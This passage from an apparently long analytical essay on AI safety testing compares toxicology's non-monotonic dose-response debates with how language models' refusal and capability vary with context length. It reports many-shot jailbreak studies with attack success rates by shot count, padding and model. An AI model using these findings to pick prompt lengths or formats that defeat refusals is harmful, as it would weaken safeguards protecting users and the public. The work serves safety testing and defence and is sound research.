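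Lin and Lee prove that some number of examples gives a larger error than no examples if two conditions hold: relying entirely on the most misleading cluster is worse than having no examples, and the tasks within each cluster are similar enough to one another. In their simulation, retrieval dominated up to 32 examples and the error rose. The error then fell as learning became dominant.

They also gave GPT-4 examples of an altered form of addition and scored its answers by both the ordinary rules and the altered ones.

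| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate by ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Error rate by altered addition | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

With one or two examples, GPT-4 retrieved ordinary addition, and with more it learned the altered version. As examples are added, the error rate therefore falls and then rises if ordinary sums count as correct, but falls steadily if the altered sums do.

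In a safety test, ordinary addition would correspond to the model's usual behavior of refusing, and the altered version to complying. A few examples of compliance might strengthen refusal by making a request easier to recognize as harmful, but many examples could then override it, so the failure rate would fall and then rise. The rate could instead rise and then fall if the examples showed safe behavior but at first resembled some other task. Lin and Lee did not test either case, and their theory assumes linear tasks and examples without errors. The theory also concerns the number of examples, so it doesn't predict that the failure rate will reverse direction when the added text is blank or irrelevant.

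Lin and Lee's work does include a case where short tests did not show a change in the error rate's direction. Earlier researchers had found that with up to 32 examples, random labels worked nearly as well as correct ones. When Lin and Lee tested more examples on other models with longer context windows, the error rate with random labels started to climb.

### Training at certain lengths

A model may also behave best at the lengths it was trained on. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained small models to edit strings of 11 to 15 characters, then tested them on new strings of different lengths.

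| Task | 0 to 10 characters | 11 to 15 | 16 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the last character | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse the string | 0% | 84.4% | 0% |

Accuracy collapsed on shorter strings as well as longer ones, so difficulty can't explain the drop. In English-to-Czech translation, too, models did best at sentence lengths close to those in their training data. Models trained on short sentences joined into longer examples did about as well on long sentences as a model trained on real long ones, unless the original sentences were very short. This suggests that the lengths in the training data caused the pattern. However, performance depended on the length of the output, whereas the concern in safety testing is the length of the input.

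If refusal works like these skills, it should be most reliable at the lengths where developers trained it, and the failure rate should be U-shaped. Training that covered short chats and very long documents but little in between could make failures more common at the middle lengths. Shah and colleagues suspect something similar, since safety training typically shows a harmful request followed immediately by a refusal. But results from small models trained on five string lengths may not apply to current models, whose training covers a huge range of lengths. A developer could test the idea by checking whether refusal rates change at the edges of the range of lengths used in safety training.

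### Capability at long lengths in current models

The invented model is nearly harmless at 512,000 tokens only because it can no longer do much. Some real models lose capability on that scale. In *CorpusQA* (2026), which tests analysis of large document collections, MiniMax-M1-80k scored 11.6 at 1 million tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.2 at 128,000 tokens to 50.7 at 1 million. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 11 models lost an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, and the smallest loss was 11.2.

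Stronger models keep much more of their ability. In GraphWalks, a model traces connections through a network that fills its input. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that on the harder task, at 256,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 38.7%, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 80.0%. On an easier task at the same lengths, Mythos Preview scored 97.7%, according to the summary's *Section 6*.

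The length at which models' scores diverge depends on the test. *ATLAS* (2026) covers 26 models from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Most declined gradually up to 128,000, but beyond that some dropped sharply while others lost only 5 to 15 points. For the agents in *LOCA-bench* (2026), the gap appeared at around 32,000 tokens, and at longer lengths the leading models were two to three times as accurate as the open-source ones. Scores also depend on task difficulty. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well at 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores collapsed when the tasks got harder.

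These benchmarks probably overstate how much protection a long input gives. They require the model to find and combine information from across the input, but the model may be able to answer a harmful request surrounded by padding once it finds the request, without using the padding. Long-context scores are a better guide for harmful tasks that depend on the whole input, such as those where an agent has to use information it found many steps earlier.

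*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much capability models lost when 28 jailbreaks were applied to five benchmarks made up mainly of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its usual accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But the paper used token count as a measure of complexity, and 19 of the 28 jailbreaks involved ciphers, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

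Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy, should not rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable. The loss of capability, and so the protection it gives, may be greater for agents. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful fell by 40% on average under some of the same jailbreaks.

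Better capability changes both the height and the shape of the harm curve. In the next table, the invented model has the same refusal rates as before, and only its capability changes.

| Harm | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original capability | 5% | 18% | 40% | 28% | 8% |
| Same decline, but at lengths four times as long | 5% | 19% | 45% | 56% | 32% |
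| Capability stays at 95% | 5% | 19% | 48% | 67% | 76% |

In the second row, the peak moves from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 and gets higher. In the third, it disappears, and harm rises all the way to the longest input. A test at 512,000 tokens would reveal the failure that it did not reveal in the original model. After upgrading a model, a developer therefore can't assume that the peak is in the same place or that the harm rate at the longest length is still low. By contrast, if the model refused 95% of requests at every length, harm could never exceed 5%, however capable the model became.

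## What toxicology learned about doses that change direction

Toxicologists also have to judge a whole range of doses by testing only a few, and they have argued for years over chemicals whose effects may change direction between or below the tested doses. Unlike most AI safety testers, they start at the top of the range, giving animals large doses and inferring that small ones are safe.

### How a standard study arrives at a safe dose

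In a standard animal study, researchers compare an untreated control group with about three groups that receive different doses. The highest dose is close to the most that the animals can tolerate, which gives any harm a good chance of showing up in a small number of animals. The researchers then look for the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which they see no harmful effect. Regulators divide the NOAEL by an uncertainty factor, commonly 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and from one person to another.

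Suppose a chemical harms rats at 250 and 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day but not at 10. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is 10, and the safe daily intake for people is a hundredth of that, 0.1. The study tested no dose below 10.

Regulators go beyond the measurements and assume monotonicity when they treat every dose below the NOAEL as safe. Dividing the NOAEL by 100 relies on the same assumption, because a smaller dose is safer only if the effect doesn't grow as the dose shrinks. The NOAEL also depends on how many animals the researchers used. If none of 20 animals shows an effect, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

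A developer who tests a model only at its full context window and then approves all shorter inputs is making the toxicologist's inference.

### Effects below an apparent no-effect dose

Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans, weakly mimics the hormone estrogen. Wei and colleagues gave it to rats during pregnancy and nursing, at 50, 250 or 1,250 micrograms (μg) per kilogram per day. The offspring in the 50 μg group became heavier and fatter than the controls, but those in the two higher-dose groups did not. If the researchers had tested only the two higher doses, they would have reported a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) of 1,250 μg.

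Dividing 1,250 μg by 100 gives 12.5 μg, so in this case the uncertainty factor would have excluded the harmful dose by luck. A factor of 10 would not have excluded it. The study tested no dose below 50 μg, so it can't show whether 12.5 μg is safe.

Other studies of BPA and weight disagree. Rubin, Schaeberle and Soto (2019), in *The Case for BPA as an Obesogen*, cite 14 animal studies that found increased weight or fat after early exposure, five that found a decrease and two that found no change. (One study found both an increase and a decrease.) They attribute the disagreement to differences in strain, diet, housing, timing and dose. In their own mice, some exposed females were hyperactive and stayed lean although they ate more. The exposed group's average weight did not differ from the controls' unless those females were excluded, in which case it was higher. Hyperactivity is a reasonable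 explanation, but because the difference appeared only after the researchers excluded some animals, it needs to be confirmed in new ones.

Myers, Zoeller and vom Saal (2009) give another example in *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity*. BPA made prostate cancer cells multiply faster than controls at 1 and 10 nanomolar, but not at 100. Someone testing downward from high doses would have stopped at 100 nanomolar and called it the NOAEL.

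The other example concerns DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible, and aromatase, an enzyme that produces estrogen. A high dose of DEHP raised aromatase activity in the brains of newborn male rats, and a dose 100 times lower appeared to do nothing. The researchers kept testing and found that a dose 37 times lower than that reduced the enzyme's activity. Because the low dose had the opposite effect from the high dose, the high-dose result could not be used even to predict what kind of harm to look for at low doses.

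### Why a larger dose can do less

Hormones and chemicals that imitate them act by binding to receptors in cells. According to Myers and colleagues, a very low dose can lead a cell to make more receptors, which strengthens its response, while a higher dose leads it to reduce their number (receptor down-regulation). Another explanation is that the chemical acts on two receptors with opposite effects. It binds easily to the first, which produces the effect, and binds only at higher doses to the second, which counteracts it. Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues (2015) found this to be the most commonly proposed explanation in the studies they reviewed for *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors*.

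Two steadily rising responses can combine to produce an inverted U. The share of receptors that a chemical occupies at dose d is d/(d + K), where K is the dose that fills half of them. Suppose K is 1 for the first receptor and 100 for the second, and the net effect is the first share minus the second.

| Dose | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First receptor occupied | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
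| Second receptor occupied | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Net effect | 9% | 49% | 82% | 49% | 9% |

A dose of 1,000 has the same effect as a dose of 0.1. Refusal and capability can make a model's harm rate change direction in a similar way, although they combine by multiplication.

Lagarde and colleagues list further mechanisms, including hormonal feedback, saturation of the system that breaks down the chemical, and high-dose poisoning that hides the original effect. But researchers offered no mechanism in 20 of the 51 experimental studies reviewed, and in many of the rest they proposed one without testing it.

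Alcohol is an exception. Moderate doses make mice more active, and high doses make them less active. The European Food Safety Authority's *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* describes an experiment by Escarabajal and Aragon in which one drug that interferes with the breakdown of alcohol suppressed this rise and fall, and another that acts on a different enzyme enhanced it. This is much better evidence for a mechanism than the shape of the dose-response curve, which several mechanisms could produce.

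### The dispute over how common such curves are

Vandenberg and colleagues argued in a 2012 review that non-monotonic curves are common among hormones and endocrine disruptors, the chemicals that interfere with hormones. According to Lagarde and colleagues, the review reported hundreds of possible examples, covering more than 20 natural hormones and more than 70 suspected disruptors. *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)* (Zoeller and Vandenberg, 2015) makes the same case and adds that researchers often find effects below the lowest dose that standard studies had found harmful. Myers and colleagues went further in 2009, saying that regulators had very probably underestimated risks in many decisions.

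European regulators were not persuaded. In *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors*, Andersson, Arena and colleagues (2018) report that there is no scientific consensus on the question and think standard studies are unlikely to miss the hazard. Their guidance covers only whether a substance is an endocrine disruptor, not how much of it is dangerous. This narrow scope makes their position easier to defend, because a high-dose study can show that a chemical disrupts hormones and still mislead regulators about the safe dose.

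Both sides cite contamination. In a review of BPA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggested that stray BPA in samples and test subjects could explain why reports of low-dose and non-monotonic effects were inconsistent. Rubin and colleagues mention a mouse colony accidentally exposed to BPA by damaged plastic cages, and argue that such accidents can hide a real effect. Either could be true, and in both cases contamination distorts the lowest doses most. An accidental 2 μg nearly doubles a dose of 2.5 μg but adds less than 0.1% to a dose of 2,500 μg.

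In its 2021 opinion, EFSA's Scientific Committee accepted that some non-monotonic curves are real, particularly where a chemical acts through receptors. Tropane alkaloids, plant poisons that sometimes contaminate food, slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at higher ones. EFSA had dealt with this by basing the safe dose on the slowing, which starts first. For BPA, the committee found no clear sign of a non-monotonic response. For DEHP, it found a plausible one in testosterone levels after birth and asked for more work on what that means for the safe dose.

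The committee also distinguished bends at the high end of the dose range from bends at the low end. If an effect weakens only at very high doses, the NOAEL doesn't change, because researchers have already seen the harm at lower doses. A bend near the low end can change the NOAEL and may fall among doses that nobody tested.

EFSA has since cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, from 4 μg per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, based the new limit on changes in a type of immune cell in mice. They converted the result to a human dose of 8.2 nanograms, divided by 50 and rounded. So BPA may well be dangerous at very low doses even if its dose-response curves don't bend, and the new limit doesn't settle whether they do. The European Medicines Agency disputed the re-evaluation,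 according to *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a 2023 commentary that sides with EFSA.

### Checking whether a bend is credible

Lagarde and colleagues proposed five steps for deciding whether to believe a reported bend.

1. Check the quality of the study.
2. Reject it if it has three or fewer dose groups, counting the control.
3. If the data allow, run a statistical test for non-monotonicity.
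4. If they don't, score the curve on the number of doses, the size and statistical significance of the responses, and whether another study has reproduced them.
5. Look for a biological mechanism with evidence behind it.

They scored 148 curves and rated 82 of them (55%) as at least moderately plausible.

Beausoleil, one of Lagarde's co-authors, then led a larger, stricter review for EFSA, published in 2016. It covered studies with at least five dose groups and applied six checkpoints to each data set. Each checkpoint is a question, and a data set passes if the answer is no. The right-hand column of the table adapts the questions to a model tested at several context lengths.

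| Beausoleil and colleagues' question | Counterpart for context length |
|---|---|
| Could chance variation around a flat line explain the bend? | Could the true failure rate be the same at every length? |
| Could chance variation around a monotonic curve explain it? | Could the true rate only rise, or only fall? |
| Could a single outlying dose group explain it? | Does the bend disappear without one of the lengths? |
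| Is the effect in one direction smaller than 5%? | Is either the rise or the fall too small to matter? |
| Is the curve steeper than is biologically realistic? | None, since models can change abruptly |
| Does it have more or fewer than two directions? | Does the rate zigzag? |

Only 10 of the 179 animal data sets the reviewers analyzed (6%) passed all six checkpoints, and another 36 passed five. In most, a single outlying dose group probably explained the bend. Lagarde and colleagues' scoring doesn't check separately for outlying dose groups, which may account for much of the gap between their 55% and this 6%. Their sample also differed because it included experiments on cells.

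Both reviews started from papers that mentioned non-monotonic curves, so their figures show how well supported the reports of such curves are, not how common the curves are. Some of the papers in the EFSA review did not claim to find a bend. One team designed its BPA study to look for a bend and found none, but the search still returned its paper because it mentioned non-monotonic curves.

The DEHP result for aromatase is one of the ten that passed, and the only one among the 70 data sets on BPA, DEHP and a related chemical, DBP. That makes it the best supported of the critics' examples discussed here. But aromatase activity is an intermediate step in the body's chemistry, and EFSA won't use a change at such a step to set a safe dose without evidence that the change leads to harm.

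Reviewers can also disagree about the same experiment. Jenkins and colleagues reported a non-monotonic effect of BPA on breast tumors in mice bred to develop them. Lagarde and colleagues considered this one of only two BPA studies with a plausible curve and enough evidence of a mechanism to use in risk assessment. EFSA left the study out because the agency does not set safe doses from such mice alone, and it also noted that the groups ranged from 37 to 94 animals.

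The single-dose checkpoint is the most useful of the six for testing language models, but also the riskiest. An outlying context length may reflect a formatting error in the padding or an unlucky choice of text, just as an outlying dose group may reflect a bad batch of feed or a few unusual litters. But a real failure window narrower than the gaps between tested lengths would also appear at only one length, and a tester who applied the checkpoint strictly would dismiss it. It is better to repeat the test at that length with fresh padding and to add lengths on either side.

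We can apply the check to the guardrail NemotronGuardV2, whose detection rate fell and then partly recovered as inputs grew. Without the low point at 4,096 words, the rate still rises between 16,384 and 32,768 words, but only by 3.4 points, or 1.9 standard errors. Those two lengths alone would be weak evidence of a recovery.

To estimate the probability that a dose-response curve bends, Chevillotte and colleagues simulated 10,000 curves consistent with each data set and counted the share of each shape. The result can depend heavily on how the computer draws the simulated values. When EFSA applied the method to sperm counts in rats exposed to BPA, one way of drawing the values gave a 48% probability of a U-shaped curve and 48% of a steady rise, while another gave 100% for the steady rise. EFSA's committee concluded that toxicology has no gold standard for detecting non-monotonic responses.

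### Statistical tests for a change of direction

Researchers often look for a bend by fitting the parabola y = a + bx + cx² and checking whether c differs significantly from zero. This tests for curvature, but a curve can bend without turning back. For example, true failure rates of 1%, 5%, 9%, 9% and 9% at five context lengths, each four times the previous length, rise and then level off without falling.

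If the lengths are numbered from −2 to 2, the best-fitting parabola is y = 8.31 + 2x − 0.86x². It gives failure rates of 0.9%, 5.5%, 8.3%, 9.5% and 8.9%, peaking just after the fourth length and then declining. With 1,000 requests at each length, the x² coefficient is 4.2 standard errors from zero, so a tester could easily report a highly significant inverted U even though the actual failure rate never falls.

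Lind and Mehlum's 2010 test is stricter. It detects an inverted U only if the fitted curve slopes upward at the shortest length and downward at the longest, and both slopes are statistically significant. In the example, the parabola's slope at the longest length is −1.43 points per step. With 1,000 requests per length, that is 1.5 standard errors below zero, just short of significance, so the test avoids the mistake. With 2,000, it is 2.2 standard errors below zero, and the test wrongly detects an inverted U. More data makes this error more likely because the test takes its slopes from the parabola, which is the wrong shape for this curve.

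Simonsohn's two-lines test, from 2018, replaces the parabola with two straight lines, fitted separately to the data on each side of a breakpoint. It finds a reversal only if the lines slope in opposite directions and both slopes are statistically significant. In the example, a line through the last three lengths is flat, so the test would find a decline there only by chance. Simonsohn also describes a procedure for choosing the breakpoint, designed to give the test a good chance of detecting a real reversal. The test's main drawback for context lengths is that it needs several lengths on each side of the peak.

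Mack and Wolfe's 1981 umbrella test uses only the ranking of the results. The researcher names the group where the peak should be. For each pair of groups up to the peak, the test counts how often a result from the higher dose exceeds one from the lower dose. For pairs from the peak onward, it counts the reverse. Ties count as half. If the peak is unknown, the researcher tries every position, takes the strongest result, and applies a stricter threshold to allow for the extra attempts.

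The umbrella test compares the count with what chance would produce if all the groups were the same, so a steep rise can make up for a missing fall. If we treat the five failure rates in the example as single results and put the peak at the third, all three pairs on the rising side agree with an umbrella and the three on the other side are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 4.5 out of 6, where chance would give 3. With enough data, the test would correctly reject the idea that all five lengths are alike, but that doesn't establish a decline. A tester still has to check separately that the failure rate is higher at the peak than at some longer length.

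### A disputed bend in the CLARITY-BPA study

CLARITY-BPA, a collaboration between US government agencies and university researchers, was the largest attempt to resolve the BPA dispute. The government's core study followed standard guidelines, and 14 university laboratories made more specialized measurements on tissue samples without knowing which animals had received BPA. According to the National Toxicology Program, the rats received 2.5, 25, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 μg of BPA per kilogram per day, or none. Some of the dosed rats received BPA throughout the study and others only until 21 days after birth. Other groups received an estrogen drug, to check that the experiment could detect hormonal effects.

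For *A Combined Morphometric and Statistical Approach to Assess Nonmonotonicity* (2020), Montévil and colleagues wrote software that took 91 measurements of the branching ducts in the rats' mammary glands, such as their width and thickness. At 21 days, the effects of BPA changed direction between the 25 and 250 μg doses. An analysis of all the measurements together found the same breaking point at 90 days and at six months. The Health and Environment Alliance (HEAL), a campaign group that wants tighter limits on BPA, welcomed the result. HEAL's *Questions & Answers* (2020) says the analysis used a permutation test, which shuffles the dose labels many times to see how often chance produces a pattern as strong as the real one.

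EFSA's committee objected to how the researchers had chosen their curve, a straight line with a sudden step between 25 and 250 μg. The committee concluded from the researchers' description that they had placed the step there after looking at the data. A step placed where the data happen to jump will usually fit well. A permutation test can account for this, but only if it searches again for the best position for the step after every shuffle.

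The committee then ran its own tests on two of the published results.

| EFSA's test | Result |
|---|---|
| Any difference between groups in how much duct width varied | p = 0.03 |
| Any difference between groups in duct thickness | p = 0.06 |
| Straight line across the doses | p = 0.76 |
| Parabola | p = 0.23 |
| Standard toxicological curves | p > 0.05 |
| Flexible curve with four joining points | p = 0.03, which EFSA attributes to overfitting |

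A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the dose made no difference. EFSA concluded that the apparent effect came from the 25 μg group alone, and that without a biological reason for that group to stand out, chance was at least as likely an explanation.

The single-group objection is strong, but the parabola's high p-value adds little to it, because a parabola fits a narrow peak poorly. If the third-lowest of six evenly spaced groups stands out and the other five are identical, the best parabola accounts for only about a quarter of the differences between groups. So testing the quadratic term for significance can neither prove a bend nor rule one out.

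EFSA also tested only two features and didn't examine the joint analysis in which Montévil and colleagues found the same breaking point at later ages. With 91 measurements and a threshold of 5%, four or five would be significant by chance, and because the measurements describe the same glands, chance results would tend to come in groups. But chance wouldn't explain why the break appeared in the same place at three ages, unless the position found at 21 days guided the later analyses. At most, the data suggest that something may be different about the 25 μg group. Finding out whether the response peaks there, and how wide the peak is, would take a new study with doses between 2.5 and 250 μg.

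The rest of CLARITY-BPA has not settled the matter. According to *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors*, the core study and an earlier 90-day study found no consistent low-dose bends in the dose-response curves for estrogen-sensitive measurements, although the estrogen drug had clear effects. Montévil and colleagues point out that the core study found more mammary cancers at the lowest dose, among animals that stopped receiving BPA at 21 days. In *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025) used the core study to derive a NOAEL, which its published reports had not proposed. The three work for a consulting firm and for Covestro, which makes BPA. They concentrated on findings at the highest dose, 25,000 μg, that the study's researchers had thought might be due to BPA. This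 is a normal way to derive a NOAEL, but it gives little weight to an effect that appears only at a low dose.

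## Evidence from many-shot prompts

Many-shot jailbreaking is the closest thing in language model research to a dose-response study, because testers can keep doubling the number of shots and measuring the failure rate. Two studies that did this found differently shaped curves. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that the risk rises so regularly that short tests can predict it at higher shot counts. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the risk rises, falls and then rises again.

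### A steadily rising risk

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, all five gave the undesirable answer almost every time once the prompt held around 128 shots. Most of the other experiments used Claude 2.0 alone. In one, the shots showed an assistant insulting people who asked harmless questions. In another, they showed an assistant fulfilling harmful requests. The table gives the share of new requests that Claude 2.0 fulfilled after seeing those shots.

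| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The attack's success rate for insults passed 50% at around 8 shots, while 205 shots produced harmful answers only 39% to 73% of the time, depending on the category. The paper's summary slightly oversimplifies these results by saying that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256.

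Averaged over the four categories in the table, the rate rises from 0.6% at 8 shots to 59% at 205. The longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per shot. A tester who set a limit of 1% and stopped at 8 shots, or about 2,700 tokens, would have passed the model. The rate falls only once, for violent requests between 8 and 16 shots. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/256, so each presumably comes from 256 requests, and that fall is a difference of one response.

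### Predicting long prompts from short ones

When a model rarely gives harmful responses, counting them reveals little, so Anil and colleagues also measured their probability directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful answer, even if the chance is one in a million. Anil and colleagues report the negative log-probability, −ln p, which is 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 0.7 for 50%. Lower values mean the harmful answer is more likely.

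As the number of shots n grew, the average negative log-probability followed a power law:

Cn^−α + K.

C sets the starting height, α sets how quickly the value falls, and K is the level it approaches as the number of shots grows. If K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line. C determines its intercept and α determines its slope.

Suppose that a model's negative log-probability is 20n^−0.6.

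| Shots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 20.0 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Chance of the harmful answer | 0.0000002% | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 2.3% | 19% | 49% |

The chance of a failure is about 0.05% at 5 shots and 49% at 256. A tester who samples 1,000 responses at 5 shots will most likely see no failures (the probability is 61%) and pass the model. But measurements at 1, 2 and 4 shots already show that each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the negative log-probability by 0.66. Six more doublings, from 4 shots to 256, bring it to 0.7, so the tester can predict the 49% failure rate without running a long prompt.

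This is the best case for predicting long-context behavior from short tests, but the prediction depends on the constant term K. A second model, with a negative log-probability of 17n^−0.8 + 3, has almost the same values as the first at low shot counts (20.0, 12.8 and 8.6 at 1, 2 and 4 shots), but its chance of a harmful answer at 256 shots is only 4%. With noisy measurements, a tester might need to go to about 32 shots to tell the models apart, where the values are 2.5 for the first and 4.1 for the second.

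The measured probability must also track harm, as it does for yes-or-no questions, where the harmful answer is a single word. But the answer to a harmful request is long, and its negative log-probability is in the hundreds, so it can't be converted into a failure rate. It can also fall without the model becoming more willing to comply. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting to comply, which adds 6.9 to the negative log-probability, and the rest of the answer adds 200. If the shots make the answer's style more predictable and reduce the 200 to 150, the total drops from 207 to 157, but the model still refuses 999 times in 1,000. Kim and colleagues saw something like this in Llama-3.1-8B, whose negative log-probability fell consistently while its attack success rate stayed near zero at most shot counts.

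### Raising the intercept or flattening the slope

Safety training shifted the power law but did not remove it. Anil and colleagues tracked Claude models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own responses. Both raised the intercept but left the slope about the same. The researchers then trained models to respond safely to prompts with up to 10 harmful shots and tested them with up to 30, and again only the intercept rose.

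Raising the intercept delays the failure. In the invented example, doubling C from 20 to 40 cuts the chance of a harmful answer at 5 shots from 0.05% to about one in 4 million, so a short test would show a 2,000-fold improvement. But the chance still reaches 49%, at 813 shots instead of 256. In general, multiplying C by k multiplies the number of shots needed to reach a given chance by k^(1/α), which is 3.2 in this example. At 340 tokens each, 813 shots take up a little over a quarter of a 1-million-token window.

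Flattening the slope would help much more. If training left C at 20 but reduced α from 0.6 to 0.1, a full 1-million-token window of shots would give only a 0.01% chance. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept may be enough for a model with a limited window, but add that combining the shots with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the slope. They first reproduced the power law in Llama-3.1-8B. On one set of harmful requests, two AI graders judged 5% to 8% of the model's responses inappropriate with no shots, 4% to 7% with 4 shots and 44% to 46% with 48. After they fine-tuned the model on many-shot prompts followed by safe responses, the figure at 48 shots was 2%.

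Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success partly to training on examples with unfamiliar labels for the two speakers. Another possible reason is that they never tested with more shots than they used in training. Their training prompts contained up to 49 or 65 shots, depending on the dataset, and their tests stopped at 48, whereas Anil's team tested at up to three times the trained number. Ackerman and Panickssery project that on one dataset the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They couldn't check this because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens, but Kim's team ran the same model at 128,000 tokens, so the projection can be tested.

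*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) proposes an alternative to the power law, with separate terms for the model's initial probability for each task and how efficiently it learns from examples. This formula fits as accurately as earlier laws and predicted when examples would bring back behavior that training had suppressed.

A defense can also work without changing the model. When Anil's team put a warning before and after the prompt, the attack's success rate at 205 shots fell from 61% to 2%.

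### A rise, a fall and a rebound

Kim and colleagues tested eight open models from the Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 families on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They selected 50 harmful requests that models had refused without any examples, and ran each test five times with the examples shuffled. Every prompt opened with one of three instructions: an ordinary request to be helpful, a role-play jailbreak, or a more explicit jailbreak.

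The paper describes three phases: a weak point at 512 to 1,024 tokens, a decline in attack success rate (ASR), and a rebound near the maximum length. The table shows results for the six larger models with the role-play jailbreak and harmful shots of about 250 tokens each.

| Model | ASR with no shots | Early peak | Lowest rate after the peak | 512 shots (about 128,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
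| Llama-3.1-70B | 3% | 49% at 2 shots | 0% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 21% at 1 shot | 4% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 79% at 1 shot | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 26% at 2 shots | 0% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6% | 36% at 2 shots | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 10% at 2 shots | 0% | 0% |

Only two of the six models rebound strongly, and the two smaller Llama models don't rebound at all.

With the ordinary instruction, the early weak point disappears. Llama-3.1-70B stays at or below 6% up to 256 shots, then jumps to 78% at 512. Qwen2.5-7B goes from 2% at 128 shots to 10% at 256 and 92% at 512. Apart from differences of about one request, these curves never fall.

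With the explicit jailbreak, adding harmful examples can make a model less likely to comply. Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 97% of requests with no examples, none with 64, and 97% again with 512. One likely explanation is that the jailbreak comes at the start of the prompt and loses influence as more text follows it. If so, adding text can weaken an attack as well as make it harder to detect.

### Plain text instead of examples

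Kim and colleagues also replaced the shots with ordinary essays or with meaningless Latin-like filler, keeping the role-play jailbreak.

| Context length in tokens | 512 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, essays | 3% | 21% | 86% | 91% | 79% | 47% | 17% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, filler | 2% | 47% | 48% | 56% | 45% | 28% | 29% | 95% |
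| Llama-3.1-8B, essays | 4% | 22% | 30% | 44% | 33% | 14% | 6% | 0% |

The weak point moves from around 1,000 tokens to around 8,000. With essays, Llama-3.1-70B shows no rebound, and the results for both Llama models follow a smooth inverted U.

The paper concludes that context length is the main factor in whether an attack succeeds, and even harmless essays can raise the attack success rate to 91%. But length alone can't explain why, at the longest length, the same model with the same instruction fulfilled 15% of requests after essays and 95% after filler.

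### Shots against length

Kim and colleagues filled 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples to separate the effect of the number of shots from the effect of prompt length. The next table compares the three sets at equal lengths for Llama-3.1-70B with the role-play jailbreak.

| Total length of the examples | Shots of about 1,000 tokens | Shots of about 250 tokens | Shots of about 64 tokens |
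|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 61% (1 shot) | 34% (4 shots) | 73% (16 shots) |
| 8,000 | 6% (8) | 2% (32) | 68% (128) |
| 64,000 | 3% (64) | 4% (256) | 31% (1,024) |
| 128,000 | 88% (128) | 85% (512) | 80% (2,048) |

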